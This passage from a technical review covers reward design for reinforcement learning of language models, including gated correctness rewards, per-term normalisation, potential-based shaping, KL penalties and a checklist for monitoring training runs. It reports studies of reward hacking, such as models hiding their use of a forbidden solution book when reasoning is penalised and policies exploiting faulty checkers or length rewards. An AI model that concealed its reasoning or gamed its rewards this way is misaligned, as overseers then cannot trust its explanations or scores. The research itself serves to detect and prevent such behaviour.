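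Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested what happens when such a reward model favours right answers but penalises the way the language model found them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mathematics problem and a "Math Book" that contained its solution, and told it not to use the solutions. Removing the solution lowered accuracy by 18.1 points, so the model was using it. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to omit that content.

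The remedy gives the reward model evidence of whether the forbidden clue affected the answer. A program removes the clue and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the program adds a sentence stating that the clue was used to the end of the original response, and the reward model scores this longer text. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the clue led the model to the answer the clue favours. Ferreira and colleagues used these scores to train the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Besides the Math Book, they tested a task in which the model chooses a pronoun and must not rely on stereotypes about occupations. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful with their larger reward model.

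| Training | Math Book | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Admission added if the answer changes | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Admission added only if the clue's answer wins | 23.6 | 12.3 |

The added evidence clearly helped on pronouns. On the Math Book, the best version improved on the ordinary reward model by about nine of 254 problems. The ordinary reward model isn't always harmful, since a smaller one left the pronoun figure almost unchanged at 13.2 percent. The program adds the same admission whether or not the response already contains one, so concealing the use of the clue no longer raises the reward, but neither does admitting it. The main incentive is to stop using the clue.

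In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward disclosure directly. They insert a word or phrase into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's view of the motive from kindness to taking credit. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

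This training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a kind of question absent from training. Supervised training had already taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but not to mention them in explanations. What the models learned transferred only weakly between two kinds of insertion, random words and phrases that state a user's opinion. The reward has no term for correctness, and a model could earn the full reward by ignoring every insertion and mentioning none.

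A model can acknowledge hints more often and still follow more of them without saying so. Yu, Chen and colleagues gave their models hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a hint changed the answer, the shuffling-trained model acknowledged it 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 18.8 percent after correctness-only training and 10.7 percent with the CIR reward. But the shuffling-trained model also followed wrong hints more often, 21.8 percent of the time compared with 13.9 percent after correctness-only training. Multiplying the average rates of following hints and not acknowledging them suggests that the model followed a hint without acknowledging it roughly 14 percent of the time after training with shuffling and 11 percent after training on correctness alone.

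## Choosing how to combine and monitor the terms

The rewards for the four responses from the first section depend heavily on the rule for combining the terms. Averaging each response's two soft scores gives 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.65 for C and 0.35 for D. The table compares a weighted sum (0.4 on correctness, 0.6 on the soft score), a gate with λ = 1, and HERO's stratified normalisation with a range of 0.05.

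| Response | Answer | Reward, sum | Advantage, sum | Reward, gate | Advantage, gate | Reward, stratified | Advantage, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0.60 | +0.67 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| B | wrong | 0.54 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| C | correct | 0.79 | +1.34 | 0.825 | +1.28 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| D | wrong | 0.21 | −1.48 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

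The gate and stratified normalisation both reinforce A and discourage B. The gate treats the two wrong answers, B and D, alike, while stratified normalisation discourages D slightly more. The gap between the two right answers is 0.62 with the gate and 0.20 with stratified normalisation, so with these settings explanation quality counts for more under the gate.

### What a gate leaves open

Under a gate a wrong answer earns nothing, but the less accurate of two policies can still earn more on average. The first section compared a strategy with accuracy 0.60 and similarity 0.50 with one that imitates the reference texts, with accuracy 0.50 and similarity 0.95. If similarity is the same for right and wrong answers, the average gated reward is

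accuracy × (1 + λ · similarity) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, the accurate strategy earns 0.50 and the imitator 0.49. With λ = 1, they earn 0.45 and 0.49. The imitator earns more once λ exceeds 0.1/0.175, or about 0.57. Theorem 2 guarantees that a gate favours correctness, but it assumes that both strategies are equally likely to earn both rewards, so it doesn't apply here. If we read the similarities as chances of passing a yes-or-no test, the accurate strategy earns both rewards 30 percent of the time and the imitator 47.5 percent.

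A small λ limits the loss of accuracy. The average gated reward, multiplied by 1 + λ, lies between the accuracy and (1 + λ) times the accuracy. The policy with the highest average reward therefore reaches at least 1/(1 + λ) of the best achievable accuracy. That fraction is half for λ = 1 and 91 percent for λ = 0.1. GRPO weakens this protection because, in groups where every answer is right, λ cancels and the soft score alone ranks the responses.

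Such groups become more common as a policy improves. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with correctness as the only reward. The share of responses with zero advantage, because the answers in their group were all right or all wrong, rose from about 40 to 69 percent. *ReCode* (2025), on programming, and *HaPRL* (2026), on agents that search for visual information, both describe the ability to learn from all-right groups as a benefit of a gated score.

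A soft score applied only to right answers can help or harm, depending on the score. In Tan and colleagues' method, a judge model compares each right answer with a reference solution and scores its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. They standardise these scores among the right answers only, then add the result to the usual advantage for correctness. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 50.0 percent and ended at 49.7. When they replaced the judge's score with response length, still only among right answers, accuracy peaked at 47.0 percent and fell to 40.5. Random scores also did worse than correctness alone.

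They also tried multiplying correctness by the judge's score, which reached only 46.7 percent, about the same as correctness alone. When every answer in a group is right, the product equals the judge's score, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages as their own method does. This contradicts part of their explanation, which is that the product gives almost no signal in those groups. Any real difference must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where the gap between right and wrong can outweigh the differences in quality.

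Gating works only if some attempts earn credit for correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that gating stopped reward hacking in an agent, but attributes this partly to a correctness measure that gave partial credit, which kept the gate open for a useful share of attempts. If nearly every attempt scores zero, the gate blocks the soft score too. The suggested remedies are to do supervised training first, give partial credit, or start with easier problems.

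A term outside the gate can also undo some of its protection. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, trained an agent to answer questions about long videos with the reward

R = correct · (1 + 0.3 · evidence − 0.2 · no search) − 0.3 · cost

"Evidence" is the share of searches whose results match the right answer, and "no search" is 1 if the agent answers without searching. "Cost" rises with the number of turns and with malformed or blocked actions. When every answer in a group is wrong, cost alone determines how the attempts rank, so GRPO reinforces the wrong attempt with the lowest cost. The paper doesn't test this term separately, but accuracy rose from 57.9 to 60.4 percent with this reward, so any harm was limited.

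Another design applies the soft score after GRPO has computed the advantages. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores only to divide a response's update among its steps. If two equally long steps in a successful repair score 0.9 and 0.3, their updates get weights of 1.5 and 0.5. When all responses have the same reward, the advantage is zero and the weights have no effect. With these scores, accuracy rose from 48 to 53 percent, and the average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0. But this design can't make a well-explained right answer more likely than a badly explained one.

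### Should wrong answers receive a soft score?

Tao and colleagues found that grading wrong answers helped more than grading right ones. Tu, Li and Wen (2026) concluded the opposite in *H²R*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 mathematics problems, many of which ask for a proof. A judge model decided whether each answer was correct and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. A right answer earned 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, rating/4) and a wrong one earned nothing. Of 46 test problems, the model solved 21 (45.65 percent) with this gate, 19 (41.30 percent) when wrong answers earned some reward, and 18 (39.13 percent) without a gate. These differences could easily be chance.

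Checkers sometimes reject right answers, but that can't be the main explanation for the disagreement. A soft score can restore part of the credit those answers lose. However, Tao and colleagues made their comparison on training problems they had selected because the checker accepted a model's solutions. The checker should rarely reject right answers on such problems, and grading wrong answers still helped. Rejected right answers may have added to HERO's larger lead on problems that are hard to check.

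The task matters more, since scoring wrong answers can help most when every attempt fails. If a judge chooses correctly between two responses 75 percent of the time, eight independent attempts would all fail on about one prompt in 65,000. For the first section's example, a question the model solves 5 percent of the time, they would all fail about two times in three. Real attempts at a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so both figures are too low. The low rate for the judge fits the small effect of the gate in RM-NLHF. However, all-wrong groups were also common in the brevity experiments by Li and colleagues, where rewarding wrong answers ruined accuracy.

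The kind of score is the remaining explanation and has the best support. AceMath usually ranks right answers above wrong ones, so its scores plausibly indicate which failed attempt came closest, whereas brevity does not. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, standardising the length score over all responses brought accuracy down to 1.7 percent, compared with 40.5 percent when only right answers counted. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) applies this distinction in two stages of training. In the first stage, credit for partial progress can distinguish between wrong answers, but in the second, a judge scores conciseness and organisation only when the answer is right. Still, no experiment here varies the score, the checker and the task one at a time.

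A middle position is to score wrong answers but subtract the average score of the wrong answers in the group, as *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) does. In its example, a fluent but wrong solution scores 0.736 and the average is 0.643, so the solution gets a bonus of only 0.093. The method multiplies this bonus by a weight and adds it to the advantage for correctness without dividing by the standard deviation, so the weight keeps its effect when every answer is wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.9 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for training on correctness alone with twice as many responses per question. The method also penalises erratic step scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

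Giving every wrong answer the same bonus makes wrong answers as a group more likely, and the subtraction removes that effect. Their explanation, that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, is therefore doubtful.

For similarity to a reference rationale, gating on correctness seems the safer default, because a rationale's resemblance to the reference is weak evidence that a wrong answer was nearly right. This is a judgement, and Gulluk and Gevaert's ungated similarity score did raise accuracy. A developer can easily test the assumption by taking groups that contain both right and wrong answers and counting how often the similarity score ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

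### Normalising each term separately

GDPO, developed by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, with weights if any are used, then standardises the totals over the whole training batch. This is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither. GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 if it earns one and ±1.41 if it earns both.

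Normalising the terms separately doesn't put correctness first. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the four responses in the opening table get −0.32, +0.43, +0.68 and −0.79 before the batch step. Training would discourage the right answer A and reinforce the wrong answer B more than under the plain sum. This happens because the soft scores vary less than correctness in this group, and standardising each term removes that difference.

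Liu and colleagues combined GDPO with a gate to train DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows percentages, and the last column averages the five benchmarks they report.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
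| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, length reward for right answers only | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 |
| GDPO, length reward for right answers only | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 |

Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how many responses exceeded the limit, but adding the gate had a large effect. Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but not average accuracy. Only the gate combined with GDPO clearly improved both. The table has no run trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

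Ichihara and colleagues conclude that MO-GRPO, which also standardises rewards separately, consistently avoids reward hacking, but it lost correctness in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because giving rewards equal influence doesn't make them equally easy to earn. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, but it probably has the same weakness, because its batch step only rescales advantages that already average zero in every group. In a smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under GDPO too, and correctness dipped before recovering.

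### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. A function Φ, the potential, gives every state a value. Moving from state s to state s′ earns a bonus of

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and γ is usually 1. Suppose the potential is 0.2 for the prompt, then 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 after three steps, and 0 once the response ends. The bonuses are +0.7, −0.6, +0.5 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. Every other response to this prompt also gets −0.2 in total, so padding earns nothing.

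The guarantee requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state, the same discount as in training, and the same potential at the end of every response. A similarity score for the finished rationale breaks the last condition because it adds more to some responses than to others. The Delta method for step scores nearly meets the conditions, but its total equals the score of the first step, which the policy writes and can therefore inflate.

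Where the guarantee holds, it also limits what shaping can do. If GRPO gives each response a single advantage based on its total reward, the bonuses cancel out, so they help only when training credits steps separately. If the underlying reward is correctness alone, shaping may help the policy find right answers sooner, but it can't create a preference for better explanations. A developer who wants that preference has to change which policies are best, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

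### Ensembles and KL penalties

A reward-model ensemble scores each response with several models and combines the scores, for example by taking the lowest. If three models give 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3, the response gets 0.3, so a policy can't raise its reward by exploiting an error that only one model makes. It can still exploit errors that all the models share.

Combining several similarity measures has the same limitation. When the spironolactone warning is missing its "not", the lowest of its word F1, ROUGE-L and Jaccard scores is still 0.94, while the lowest for the accurate paraphrase is 0.14. An ensemble needs members that fail in different ways, such as a similarity measure and a judge that checks for contradictions.

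A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Suppose the starting model takes a shortcut once in a million responses. Always taking it means a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty is 0.014, which is tiny compared with an extra reward of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, more than the extra reward, but this weight also penalizes the movement a policy needs to learn to solve harder problems. This is consistent with the experiments in which a small penalty failed to protect correctness and a much larger one prevented learning.

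Li and colleagues cite a result that a KL penalty alone fails when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning a few responses get enormously inflated scores. This is a concern for reward models whose scores have no upper limit, but not for a similarity score between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their main experiments and still improved accuracy, so the penalty isn't necessary for improvement.

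### Leaving the soft score out of training

The simplest option is to train on correctness alone and keep the soft score for evaluation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 developed strong reasoning without a process reward model, possibly because answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check. Leaving the soft score out of the reward also keeps it usable as a measure of progress, since the policy is not trained to increase it.

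Training on correctness alone does not reward a sound explanation over a lucky guess. Judges trained only on choices sometimes wrote worse critiques as training went on. Leaving out a good soft score can also reduce accuracy. In the main comparison by Tan and colleagues, correctness-only training peaked at 46.3 percent and declined to 43.0, while their method reached 51.3. On problems both models solved, theirs explicitly checked its work in 47.7 percent of responses, compared with 22.7 percent for the correctness-only model. Their judge was unusually reliable, agreeing with human graders on 94.6 percent of 332 right answers.

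A reasonable approach is to train on correctness first, then evaluate the rationales. If they are already good enough, a soft reward adds risk for little gain.

### Monitoring a training run

The following procedure assumes that a developer has decided to include a soft score.

1. Train a second copy on correctness alone. Comparing only with the untrained model can hide a loss. In one brevity run by Li and colleagues, the model beat its untrained version but fell far short of correctness-only training.

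2. Log every term separately. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), on agents that edit videos, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent ran out of room before finishing in 44.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent when only the outcome counted. A log of the total could have missed this. It also makes sense to log soft scores separately for right and wrong answers, along with the share of groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Those additions are a judgement based on how GRPO computes advantages.

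3. Measure accuracy on held-out questions, and have people or a stronger checker review some accepted answers. New questions alone aren't enough if the same faulty checker marks them. In the digit task that Moya and colleagues designed, acceptance on test prompts reached 99.4 percent while only 2.2 percent of responses were correct.

4. Track length and repetition. When Tan and colleagues used the judge's score as the only reward, responses began to grow rapidly at step 300, but accuracy did not crash until after step 600. Length gave an early warning there. It can't serve as an alarm by itself, because responses also grew to about 4,600 tokens in their successful run, and brevity rewards cause the opposite problem. Extremes deserve attention as well as averages. In one GRPO run by Liu and colleagues, the length reward stayed nearly perfect while the longest responses grew sharply.

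5. Score the rationales with a measure that isn't part of the reward. Experiments that evaluated a model with its own training score were circular, so the need for a separate measure is well supported. Which one to use is a judgement, but it should differ in kind, as blind human ratings differ from embedding similarity. The training score also needs regular comparison with human labels on recent responses, since both ROUGE and the frozen MetaRM became less accurate as the policy changed.

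6. Set a stopping rule before training starts. For example, a developer could stop when held-out accuracy has been at least 5 points below its earlier best in two evaluations in a row. With 500 questions and 60 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a smaller threshold would often react to noise. These numbers are a judgement, and so is the exact form of the rule.

After stopping, it is probably better to return to a checkpoint from before the decline than to lower the soft weight and continue. In the brevity runs with the Lagrangian method, accuracy did not recover even after the weight fell to zero. Planning from the start to reduce the weight has worked better. The video-editing agents scored 0.568 on three types of task when the process weight decayed during training, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, and improved more on a fourth. Because the stopping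 rule selects a checkpoint by its held-out accuracy, that accuracy will be slightly too high, and the final result needs to be measured on new questions.
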